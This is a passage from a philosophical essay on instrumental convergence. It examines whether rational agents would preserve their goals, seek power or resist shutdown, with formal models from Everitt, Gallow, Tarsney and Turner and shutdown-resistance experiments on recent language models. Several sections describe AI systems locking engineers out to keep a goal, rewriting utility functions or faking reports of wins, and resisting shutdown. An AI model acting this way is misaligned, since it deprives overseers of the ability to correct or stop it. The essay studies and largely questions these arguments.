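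The trade-off is less sharp for a machine that intends to compute as many digits as it can, since almost anything that adds to the total is then necessary. But coherence doesn't always require the machine to get processors in a particular way. If two suppliers are equally good, it can coherently refuse to buy from one as long as it intends to buy from the other.

Coherence might also require agents to intend some means that almost every agent needs. Any machine needs electricity, whether it computes pi or counts sand. But under the standard definition, the requirement applies only if the machine believes that it will fail unless it intends to secure the electricity. If its owners will keep it running anyway, it can pursue its goal without intending to secure anything. The requirement would apply if the machine came to believe that the supply would stop unless it acted. This supports a modest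 version of convergence, in which agents that keep their goals must intend to get what they believe they can't do without, but it doesn't support acquiring as much as possible.

Value-based theories could support a different kind of convergence, although none of these philosophers draws this conclusion either. Raz used the case of Annabel and her child to argue that people can have reason to facilitate things that are not their goals. Suppose the pi machine could use extra processors to help doctors find a cure for a disease. On Raz's view, it could then have a reason to carry out a plan that involved acquiring them, even if it cared only about digits of pi and more digits were worthless.

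Money and computing power can contribute to so many worthwhile things that almost any sufficiently capable agent might have a reason of this kind to acquire them, whatever its goal. But the reason would come from the value of helping patients, which would also count against taking the processors from a hospital. If White is right that we have reason to take means for the sake of particular goals, the machine would have a reason to acquire processors to help find the cure, but not to compute more digits of pi.

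## Is it irrational for an agent to let its goal be changed?

Suppose the engineers who run the pi machine decide that it should count grains of sand instead. They will replace its goal at noon tomorrow unless the machine locks them out by changing a password. Bostrom thought that an agent in this position has an instrumental reason to prevent the change, because it is more likely to keep computing digits if that is still its goal. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, makes nearly the same argument.

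The argument assumes that the machine's own later efforts will make a difference. If it could start a second computer that would go on computing digits whatever happened to the first, it would lose little by switching to sand. Where those efforts do matter, it is hard to deny that keeping the goal would help, but it is less clear that the machine would be irrational to let the engineers change it.

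### When changing a goal is the best way to achieve it

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent, also called Sia, who repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Her only goal at present is to press the left button as many times as possible. Whichever button she presses, her goal becomes pressing the other one as many times as possible. So Sia can keep her present goal only by pressing the right button, which does nothing to achieve it.

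Suppose Sia gets five presses and always presses the button she wants at the time. She will press left, right, left, right, left, so she presses the left button three times. If she protected her goal every time, she would press the right button five times and never press the left one. Gallow concludes that Sia has no instrumental reason to preserve her goal, because changing it is the best means to achieving it.

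The button example is contrived, but Gallow also proves a more general result about single decisions. If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires would make the first more rational, and infinitely many would make the second more rational. So keeping a goal can't be the best choice for every possible agent.

Bostrom did not claim that it is irrational for an agent to let its goal be changed, and he listed several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. For example, a supplier might trust the pi machine with processors on credit only if the machine can show that it values paying its debts as an end in itself. The machine might then compute more digits by giving itself that second final goal. An agent might also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about them, or because it has the final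 goal of becoming compassionate. Finally, an agent might do better to delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely to affect any decision.

In these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves a goal it already has. Such cases are exceptions to the rule that keeping a goal helps to achieve it, but they don't justify dropping a goal when keeping it would have helped.

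### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent is not instrumentally irrational for abandoning its goal, even if keeping the goal would have made success more likely.

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who gives up medicine to count blades of grass might be making a mistake about ends, but she makes no mistake about means if she counts efficiently. Southan and colleagues think that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, because the thesis is supposed to cover even agents with pointless goals. An ends-rational machine might notice that calculating digits of pi was pointless and give it up.

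Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have.
2. Until an agent drops a goal, it can do everything that the goal requires of it at the time.
3. Once the agent has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means.
4. So an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal that it has.

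The wide-scope view supports the argument because it lets an agent satisfy the requirement of means-end coherence by giving up its goal. It is hard to see how dropping the goal could also violate that requirement. On the narrow-scope view, an agent must intend the means for as long as it has the goal, but this requirement also lapses when the goal is gone.

Southan and colleagues deny only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep a goal. They agree with Bostrom that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can be perfectly rational to keep its goal for that reason. They do not predict that machines will abandon their goals.

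They also allow that an agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a drug that would make them a murderer, and a person might be happier with their current values. But the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to apply to machines that may have no moral beliefs and no well-being, so reasons like these cannot support it.

### Marian and the blue wall

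In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day, she can press a button that will preserve this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She spends the first day painting and does not press the button.

| | Does she have the goal? | What she does | According to Southan and colleagues | According to the objection below |
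|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Yes | Paints half the wall and doesn't press the button | Not irrational | Irrational, because she passes up a means she knows is necessary |
| Day 2 | No | Leaves the wall half painted | Not irrational | Not irrational, because she no longer has the goal |

Everyone agrees that on the second day Marian has no more need to finish the wall than a passer-by who never wanted it to be blue. The dispute is about the first day, when she still has the goal and doesn't press the button, even though she knows the wall will never be blue unless she does. This looks like an ordinary failure to take the means, as if she had gone home and left the lid off the paint, knowing that it would dry out overnight and that she couldn't get more.

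Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure now that it will lack the means later, so they can agree that Marian should put the lid on the paint. But they make an exception when the agent will lack the goal itself. If the paint dries out, Marian will spend the second day with a goal she can't achieve. If she loses the goal, there will never be a time when she both has the goal and has failed to achieve it.

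This answer doesn't seem to work, because an agent can be irrational about means and still achieve its goal. Suppose Marian leaves the lid off, but the night happens to be so damp that the paint stays wet, and she finishes the wall the next day. She was still incoherent the evening before, when she intended to finish, believed that this required putting the lid on, and didn't intend to put it on. Her mistake was to have that combination of attitudes, regardless of how things turned out. She makes the same mistake when she declines to press the button. She intends the wall to be blue, believes that it will be blue only if she now intends to press, and doesn't intend to press. She is incoherent even though she will later stop caring about the wall.

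The answer would also excuse too much. Suppose a novelist set on finishing a book has swallowed a poison that will kill her tonight unless she takes an antidote. If she dies, she will have no goals tomorrow, so she will never both have the goal of finishing the book and have failed to finish it. Yet if she is still set on finishing it and doesn't take the antidote, she is plainly neglecting the means. Southan and colleagues could deny this and conclude that means-rationality does not require self-preservation either, but it would be easier to give up the exception.

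But the timing problem does show that we can't tell whether an agent is irrational for refusing the means until we know whether it still has the goal. Marian could decide on the first day that she doesn't care what colour the wall is. From then on, she would be coherent without pressing the button, and on the wide-scope view she would have violated nothing by changing her mind. She had probably given up the goal if she put down her brush when she refused to press the button, but she still had it if she carried on painting all afternoon to make the wall blue.

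Means-rationality thus requires Marian, on the first day, either to protect the goal or to drop it immediately. She can't coherently keep it until bedtime while knowingly letting it lapse in the night. The pi machine has the same choice before noon if it forms intentions, believes it must lock the engineers out to keep computing digits, and can give up its goal. If only the engineers can change the goal, the machine can't be coherent unless it intends to lock them out. As with the ruler who can't stop wanting power, it doesn't follow that the machine has any reason to lock them out.

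Even this much holds only if keeping the goal is necessary for achieving it. If Marian knew that her brother would probably finish the wall for her, or that she might well regain the goal after breakfast, pressing the button would be helpful but not necessary. She could then choose not to press it without being incoherent under the standard definition.

#### Goals that lapse with the wish for them

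Another example from Southan and colleagues seems to support their view. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal, and when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. Nobody would call Ronya irrational on either day.

One explanation is that Ronya changed her mind. Another is that she wanted cake only on the condition that she would still want it when it arrived, as people usually do. On this explanation, her goal gives her no reason to make sure she keeps wanting cake, so she would have no need to take a pill on Monday that would make her crave it on Tuesday.

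Some goals do not depend on the agent's still having them later. A father who wants his daughter to be safe next year wants this even if he will have stopped caring about her by then. If someone offered him a drug that would make him indifferent to her, he would worry about what might happen to her while he was indifferent, and it would not reassure him that her safety would no longer be one of his goals.

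We can describe both kinds of agent as having a goal, which may be why the two sides find each other's position puzzling. Southan and colleagues treat a goal's failure as irrelevant to an agent that no longer has the goal. This is true of Ronya but not of the father. Bostrom describes a machine that computes pi indefinitely, but his description could fit either kind of agent, because the machine could be set to produce digits at all times or to produce them only while that remains its setting.

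### Scoring the future by present or later goals

The difference between Ronya and the father has a mathematical counterpart. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied a model in which a utility function scores how well each of a series of periods goes. In each period, the agent chooses an action and can also choose the utility function that will guide it from then on. Later periods count for less, because the agent multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay.

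Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it will have in the second period, and so on, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be what happens in each period. There are then two ways to add up the scores:

- **Present-goal evaluation:** u₁(x₁) + γu₁(x₂) + γ²u₁(x₃) + …
- **Future-goal evaluation:** u₁(x₁) + γu₂(x₂) + γ²u₃(x₃) + …

The first sum uses the agent's present goal throughout. The second scores each period by the goal the agent will have then. An agent that is unsure what will happen uses the expected value of the sum. This description of the second sum is slightly simplified, because Everitt and colleagues also use a new goal to score the period in which the agent adopts it.

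Suppose a machine has the goal of making paperclips and will run for two periods, with γ = 0.9. It will make 10 paperclips in the first period whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more in the second. If it switches to the goal of baking cakes, it will instead bake 10 cakes and make no more paperclips. Each paperclip scores one point by the paperclip goal, and each cake scores one point by the cake goal.

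| How the machine evaluates the future | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to the cake goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 10 + (0.9 × 10) = 19 | 10 + (0.9 × 0) = 10 |
| By the goal it will have at the time | 10 + (0.9 × 10) = 19 | 10 + (0.9 × 10) = 19 |

Switching scores nine points lower than keeping the goal if both are judged by the machine's present goal, so by that standard the machine should keep it. The two options are equally good if judged by the goal the machine will have at the time. If cakes were easier to make and the machine could bake 30, the second sum for switching would be 10 + (0.9 × 30) = 37, and by that sum the machine should switch. The first sum would still be 10, because the paperclip goal gives no points for cakes.

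Future-goal evaluation has a strange result when the agent can choose any goal. The machine would score even higher with a goal that gave a thousand points for every cake, and highest of all with one that gave the maximum score whatever happened. Everitt and colleagues limit scores to between 0 and 1, and prove that an agent of this kind does best by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, its total over an endless series of periods would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most any agent could get.

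Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 in every situation by typing a command. If it evaluates the future by the goals it will have then, it will type the command and lose interest in chess. In the worst case, it will then care only about surviving, so that nobody can change the function back. They call such agents hedonistic, because they aim to rate their situation highly at every later time.

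An agent that evaluates the future by its present goal would leave the bug alone, because a version of itself that was satisfied with everything would win fewer games. This holds only if the agent can foresee how it would behave after the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a third agent, which uses its present goal but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now however it modifies itself. In the paperclip example, this agent would expect to make 10 paperclips in the second period even after switching to cakes. It would score both options at 19 and might switch by accident, although the true score for switching is only 10.

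#### What the proofs require of the agent

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an earlier proof that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges changes by its present one. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when this would be a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent break ties arbitrarily. They showed that if the agent uses its present goal and foresees the effects of modifying itself, every later version will act as well by the original utility function as the original agent would have. The agent may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but it won't give itself a goal that leads to worse actions.

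Their theorem supports Bostrom's argument, and Omohundro's before it, but only for agents that meet both conditions. A machine that scored the future by the goals it would have later would have no tendency to preserve its present goal. It need not be mistaken about means, since it might be choosing exactly the actions that score best by its own method. Perhaps its only lasting goal is to get high scores, and it doesn't have the goal of making paperclips. But then how an agent evaluates changes to its goal would be part of its goal, and the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals would be true partly by definition.

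Southan and colleagues do not endorse the second sum. A hedonistic agent sees something to gain from changing its goal, but they claim only that an agent that drops its goal loses nothing that means-rationality tells it to protect. In the paperclip example, they would count the second period after a switch as neither a success nor a failure for the paperclip goal. This way of counting is coherent and suits Ronya, but it doesn't suit a machine that is now comparing the 19 points it could have with 10 and that ranks its other options by the same points. If it chose the 10, it would be choosing the worse option by the only standard it was using.

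Even for agents that meet both conditions, the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, not tampering with what the function measures, so the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and always picks the best action.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the last of these assumptions. They found that when an agent only comes close to picking the best action, the ability to modify itself can make its performance deteriorate exponentially. Discounting helps explain how small errors can do so much damage. With γ = 0.9, everything after the 44th period is worth at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, when the agent makes its decision. An agent that accepts any option within 0.1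 of the best might therefore agree to a change that makes it useless from the 45th period on.

Designers also don't always want an agent to preserve its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the original utility function contains a mistake, an agent that judges changes by that function will resist having it corrected. Some designers plan to let a machine's utility function change as the machine learns what people value. An agent that judged these changes by its present function would want to modify itself to stop learning. The formal result applies whether the goal is good or badly specified.

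### Whether the goal is worth keeping

On transmission theories, if keeping a goal is a means to achieving it, the reason to keep the goal comes from whatever gives reason to achieve it. On a value-based theory, Marian has a reason to press the button if the blue wall would be worth having, but not if the colour of the wall makes no difference to anyone, however firmly she intends to paint it.

The timing problem does not arise for value-based reasons, because they do not depend on whether the agent has the goal. Raz argued that Annabel has reason to buy food for her child even though she cares only about her career. Suppose she did care about the child, but knew she would stop caring tomorrow unless she pressed a button today. The child's needs would give her a reason to press it, and a reason to buy food tomorrow whether or not she had pressed it. She should protect the goal because losing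 it would make her less likely to buy the food.

On the same theory, an agent sometimes has reason to get rid of its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else. Suppose a doctor is coming to cure him of this desire, and he could keep the doctor out by locking the door. If he intends to start the war and believes he will do so only if he intends to lock the door, he is incoherent unless he intends to lock it. But he has no reason to lock it if nothing counts in favour of the war, and he has excellent reason to let the doctor in. He could coherently let the doctor in if he first gave up his intention to start the war.

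Many changes of goal fall between these cases because they replace one worthwhile goal with another. In *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning*, White can spend his afternoon equally well visiting the museum or visiting Gilly. If he has decided on the museum and knows that a phone call from Gilly would change his mind, the value of the exhibition gives him some reason to switch off his phone. But the value of seeing Gilly gives him an equally strong reason to leave it on. If he is already outside the museum, the walk back might give him more reason to switch it off, but merely having the museum as his goal does not.

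On a desire-based theory, by contrast, the madman's desire for the war is a reason to lock the door. If only present desires count, he has most reason to lock the doctor out, but if the desires he will have after the treatment also count, his later wish to live in peace is a reason to let the doctor in. The claim that reasons come from desires therefore does not settle the earlier choice between present-goal and future-goal evaluation.

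If intentions themselves create reasons, they would also create reasons to protect those intentions. White's decision to rotate his bathroom tiles would give him a reason to avoid any friend who might talk him out of it. This is even harder to believe than the claim that the decision could justify the work itself. Chang's view avoids the problem, because other reasons already settle that he should leave the tiles alone.

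For a value-based theorist, whether the pi machine has reason to resist the engineers depends on what they plan to replace its goal with. If they want it to count sand, which is no more useful than computing more digits, it has little reason to stop them or help them, apart from any reason to respect their decision. If they want it to help doctors look for a cure, it has reason to let them. If thieves have broken in and want it to help them poison a water supply, it has strong reason to lock them out. That reason comes from the people who drink the water, so it would be just as strong if the machine had never had the goal of computing pi.

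## Do claims about reasons predict what agents will do?

We can't predict from a theory of reasons alone whether the pi machine will try to get more processors. If the digits are worthless, a value-based theorist would say that processors might be useful to the machine without giving it any reason to get them. The machine might also have a reason to get them but a stronger reason to do something else, or have most reason to get them and still not try. Or it might try to get them without having any reason to, as a poisoner does with poison.

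### From useful to pursued

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines, one about what would help an agent and the other about what it would pursue if it were rational. Only the second helps to predict behaviour, since whether something helpful is worth pursuing also depends on the effort and resources that trying would take, the risk of failure and what else the agent could do. People often blur the two claims by saying that a machine "will be incentivised" to get resources, which could mean either.

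Some people reply that trying would cost a superintelligent machine very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems right if we know nothing about the agent. But if we know that a machine wants digits of pi, we can measure the cost of acquiring processors in digits it could have computed in the meantime, and a more capable machine would probably lose fewer of them. So the reply that trying costs little works for particular goals, but not for every possible goal.

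Thorstad calls the two claims goal realization and goal pursuit. He distinguishes both from catastrophic goal pursuit, the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Most people pursue money to some extent, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So even if we could show that most agents will pursue resources, we would still have to show that they will pursue them without limit.

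People stop where they do partly because they care about several things at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that artificial agents may also have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on might serve one of these goals and conflict with another, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how much weight it gives each. This objection doesn't apply to the pi machine, which by definition has only one final goal, but it raises the question of how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

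Developers might do so by accident. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys, so that when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems will make such crude mistakes, because current language models can easily explain why the keys matter only for opening the chests. But a system could explain what people want without wanting it, just as Wallace's book burner could have explained why he should leave his roommate's books alone.

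### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

To find out what rationality alone would lead an agent to pursue, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what the agent wants. The agent is again called Sia. Each complete way that the world could turn out gets a number for how well it would satisfy her desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, on three assumptions:

- We expect the same number, on average, for every possible world.
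- A number is as likely to be above this average by any given amount as below it.
- Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the numbers for others.

Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the option is to lead to each world.

On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one of any two options. If her only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, there is a 50% chance that her desires favour seizing it.

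With three or more options, one can be more likely than another to be the best of all, even though Sia is equally likely to prefer either when she compares just those two. Suppose that two of her options each lead to a single known world, and that the third is a gamble with an equal chance of leading to any of four other worlds. Suppose also that the numbers follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of the gamble is the average of four numbers, so it is usually closer to the middle than any single number would be. In general, the standard deviation of an option's expected utility is

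σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. This comes to σ for each of the certain options and σ/2 for the gamble. The gamble is less likely to be terrible, but it is also less likely to be the best. Sia has about a 36% chance of choosing each certain option and a 28% chance of choosing the gamble.

Gallow calls this a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance. The bias is weak, and Gallow proves that it can never rule an option out. If Sia has n options, and may care about which one she takes as well as what comes of it, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one, which is 25% with three options. The bias also doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. For example, Sia might leave more to chance by making herself more intelligent, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

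Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten different prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next, but she must take the tenth if she reaches it. If her desires are random, the first prize has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait on the first day.

Gallow describes a game in which Sia, if her desires are random, is more likely to risk her life than to stay safe, even though dying would leave her with no more choices. She can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to play because playing could lead to many more choices.

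The last bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B. She will choose whichever she now prefers if she keeps her present desires, and A if she changes them. The three possible results are that she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If the strengths of her desires for these results all come from the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so there is a two-thirds chance that she will keep her desires. Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, but not all. This matches Bostrom's claim about what agents will tend to do, and doesn't conflict with the timing problem, which concerns whether an agent that drops its goal is irrational.

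Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or surviving. This is largely because Gallow assumes that knowing the number for one world doesn't help us predict the number for any other. An agent with random desires might love a world with exactly a trillion digits of pi and hate a world with one more. The assumption is false for the pi machine. If we know that it prefers two trillion digits to one trillion, we can guess that it would like three trillion even more. Processors help it because its preferences are ordered in this way.

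Gallow's results therefore count against the idea that rational agents would seek resources whatever they wanted. We learn less from them about machines that people train to do particular tasks. Gallow grants that such a machine would probably be more likely to want to do its task than to have some arbitrary desire, but sets this aside to give Bostrom's argument its best chance.

### Tarsney's definition of power

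Tarsney also considers agents with unknown goals, but assumes less about how likely each goal is. Tarsney assumes that every possible outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

The agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. At any point, it could bring about a range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power if this range is wider.

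Suppose one branch allows the agent to bring about every lottery that another branch allows, and some others. The first branch can't be worse for the agent, and for some goals it will be better, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If the first branch extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because it could make its preferred outcomes at least slightly more probable, whatever they are. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that branch.

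Tarsney thinks this gives some support to the claim that agents will try to survive. An agent that has been destroyed can't influence anything. If surviving and doing nothing would affect the world in the same way as being destroyed, then an agent that survives can still bring about any outcome that its destruction would, and possibly others.

Gallow worries that claims like this are too easy to establish. If power means being able to achieve your goals at no cost, it is trivially useful. Free birthday candles are trivially useful too, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents would accept some cost or risk to gain power. But Tarsney agrees that real choices seldom fit the definitions, because most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed.

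This problem is worse if agents care about how they achieve things. If an outcome includes the fact that the agent stole its processors, the agent can't get that outcome by buying them, and neither option gives it everything the other does. Tarsney's looser definition compares how wide the ranges are, regardless of which outcomes they contain. Agents with unknown goals are still more likely to choose a branch whose range is wider in every direction, but they are no longer certain to.

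#### Options that cannot be ranked

Even the looser definition leaves many options unranked. This example uses the numbers from Tarsney's proof for the three-outcome case. Suppose a lottery will decide whether you spend your holiday at the beach, in the mountains or in a city. In one version, you can rule out one of the three, which gives each of the others a 50% chance. In the other, you can raise the chance of one to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the others. An outcome you like is worth 1 and one you dislike is worth 0.

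| What you want | Expected value if you can strike one out | Expected value if you can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except the beach | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only the beach | 0.5 | 0.6 |

People who are easy to please would rather be able to strike one out, while people who are hard to please would rather be able to favour one. Without knowing which sort of person is more common, we can't say which version a stranger would probably choose. Tarsney proves more generally that no way of ranking every pair of options, by power or by anything else, correctly predicts what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

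#### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power could achieve almost the best possible result for whatever goal it has.

Whether an agent would try to get such power depends on how likely it is to succeed and on what happens if it doesn't try. Suppose that the best possible outcome is worth 1 to the agent, near-absolute power is worth 0.99, and a failed attempt is worth 0. If not trying is worth 0.6, the agent should try only if its chance of success exceeds about 61%. If not trying is worth 0.1, a chance of just over 10% is enough. Tarsney expects power to predict much less about what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute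 power and seeking more is usually risky.

An agent can also have great power without taking any from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another friend suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney thinks power is likely to involve conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the conditions for this to future work.

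### Turner's theorem and Thorstad's objections

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a well-known result about power in 2021. As Thorstad explains, their model contains a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between states to collect as much reward as it can. They asked what the agent would do if the same rewards were attached to different states.

For example, suppose that a machine can switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. The rewards for these four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Switching off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible assignments, so the machine does better by staying on in the other 18. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that if one action opens up at least as many possibilities as another, then it is the better choice under at least as many assignments of the rewards. A machine that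 is switched off can't reach any other state, so avoiding being switched off is better under most assignments. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents of this kind would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't support this conjecture. Avoiding shutdown is different from taking control of the world, and an agent might keep its options open to help people or save whales.

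Thorstad also describes a way to reverse the result, which is to replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten out of 13 arrangements, or about 77%. By Turner's reasoning, most machines would go there and count sheep forever. If this is right, we can easily make them harmless. If it isn't, presumably because the ten states would be nearly the same to a machine, then we can't predict what machines will do by counting arrangements.

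The second answer seems more plausible, but it raises a problem for Gallow's bias towards further choices. If nine of Sia's ten prizes were nearly identical, she would have much less reason to wait than if they were all different. The number of options an agent has depends on how finely we divide them, and it is hard to know which divisions matter to the agent without knowing something about what it wants.

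Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents don't get their values by shuffling. Suppose Thorstad could help an old woman across the street or rob her. Helping is worth 1 to him and robbing her is worth −100. If we swapped the values, he would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, he would commit a crime under most arrangements of his values. But this doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one, because he learned his values from experience. The same might be true of a machine that learns its values in training.

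Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to take training into account. As Thorstad describes their model, the agent learns some set of rewards that would lead it to behave perfectly in training, and every such set is equally likely. Training is therefore no evidence of what the agent will do in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a machine that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

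Thorstad is right that these possibilities are not equally likely. But the agent that collected keys shows that systems sometimes learn the wrong thing in training and act on it in a new situation. How often this happens depends on how particular systems learn, so we can't work it out from these theorems.

### How strong a prediction the argument needs

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in their reply to Svarc, use instrumental convergence as one of several considerations that make people less likely to succeed in aligning very powerful systems. They don't claim to prove that machines will take over.

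They divide the question into three: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation at some point over a long period, how likely people are to be treating it very badly at that point, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If these probabilities were, for illustration, 50%, 40% and 20%, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument requires only that the probability of successful alignment fall by a few percentage points.

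This is a reasonable way to think about risk, and it doesn't require catastrophic goal pursuit to be true of a wide range of agents. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But the claim that power is useful for most goals doesn't supply any of the three probabilities. We would have to estimate those from evidence about how machines behave and how people are likely to treat them.

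### The theory of reasons behind the models

All these models come closest to desire-based transmission. The agent's utilities or rewards take the place of its desires, and an action counts as better if it makes desired outcomes more likely, whether or not the goal is worth pursuing.

An agent's earlier decisions mostly make no difference to what it should do next either. The exception is what Gallow calls a resolute agent, which chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another action later has a higher expected utility. This is closer to an intention-based theory, because the agent treats having settled on a plan as relevant to what it should do next. The more orthodox "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that. Gallow finds that both kinds of agent are biased towards actions that give them more choices later.

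Agents in Tarsney's model are certain that their utilities won't change, so giving up the goal isn't an option for them. The model therefore leaves out one way to satisfy the wide-scope requirement, and it suits an agent whose goal can't change better than a machine that could decline a user's task.

However, someone can accept the theorems and reject the desire-based theory. The theorems concern what an agent will choose if it maximises expected utility, and the utilities could describe only what it is disposed to choose. A value-based theorist can agree that a machine built this way would seize processors to compute worthless digits, but still deny that it would have any reason to do so.

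### Experiments on language models

Researchers can observe how existing systems behave instead of guessing at their goals, but the same behavior can have different causes. A language model that resists being switched off may have worked out that staying on would help it achieve a goal. It may instead have received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, or it may be repeating a pattern from its training, which probably included many stories about machines that fight to survive.

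#### Conflicting instructions about shutdown

In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the models that they would be shut down if they asked for the next problem. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

The models had an instruction to finish the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

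Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, and that they would be wiped. If the models had been protecting themselves, this news should have made them resist more. The result suggests that they had mainly been confused about which instruction to follow.

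The models may still have been reasoning about means. A model whose goal was to do what the user wanted might keep solving problems while it thought the user wanted answers, and stop as soon as it learned that the user didn't. This would be good means-end reasoning, but from a goal that didn't favour survival.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate some of these explanations. The researchers tested ten models, in 1,680 total runs, on tasks where breaking an instruction might help. They varied how useful it would be to break the instruction, how clear the instruction was, and whether the model could complete the task without breaking it. If models break equally clear instructions more often when doing so is more useful, confusion is a less likely explanation. The researchers concluded that models sometimes broke instructions for instrumental reasons, but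 that this was relatively rare and did not necessarily result from strategic planning against people.

#### How training changes the answers

If convergent means serve most goals, training a model to achieve goals might make it more inclined to pursue those means. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. The developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check, such as maths and coding.

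The researchers gave the same 76 tasks to copies of the model from 16 stages. The tasks covered six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of such behaviour, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
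| After comparing answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

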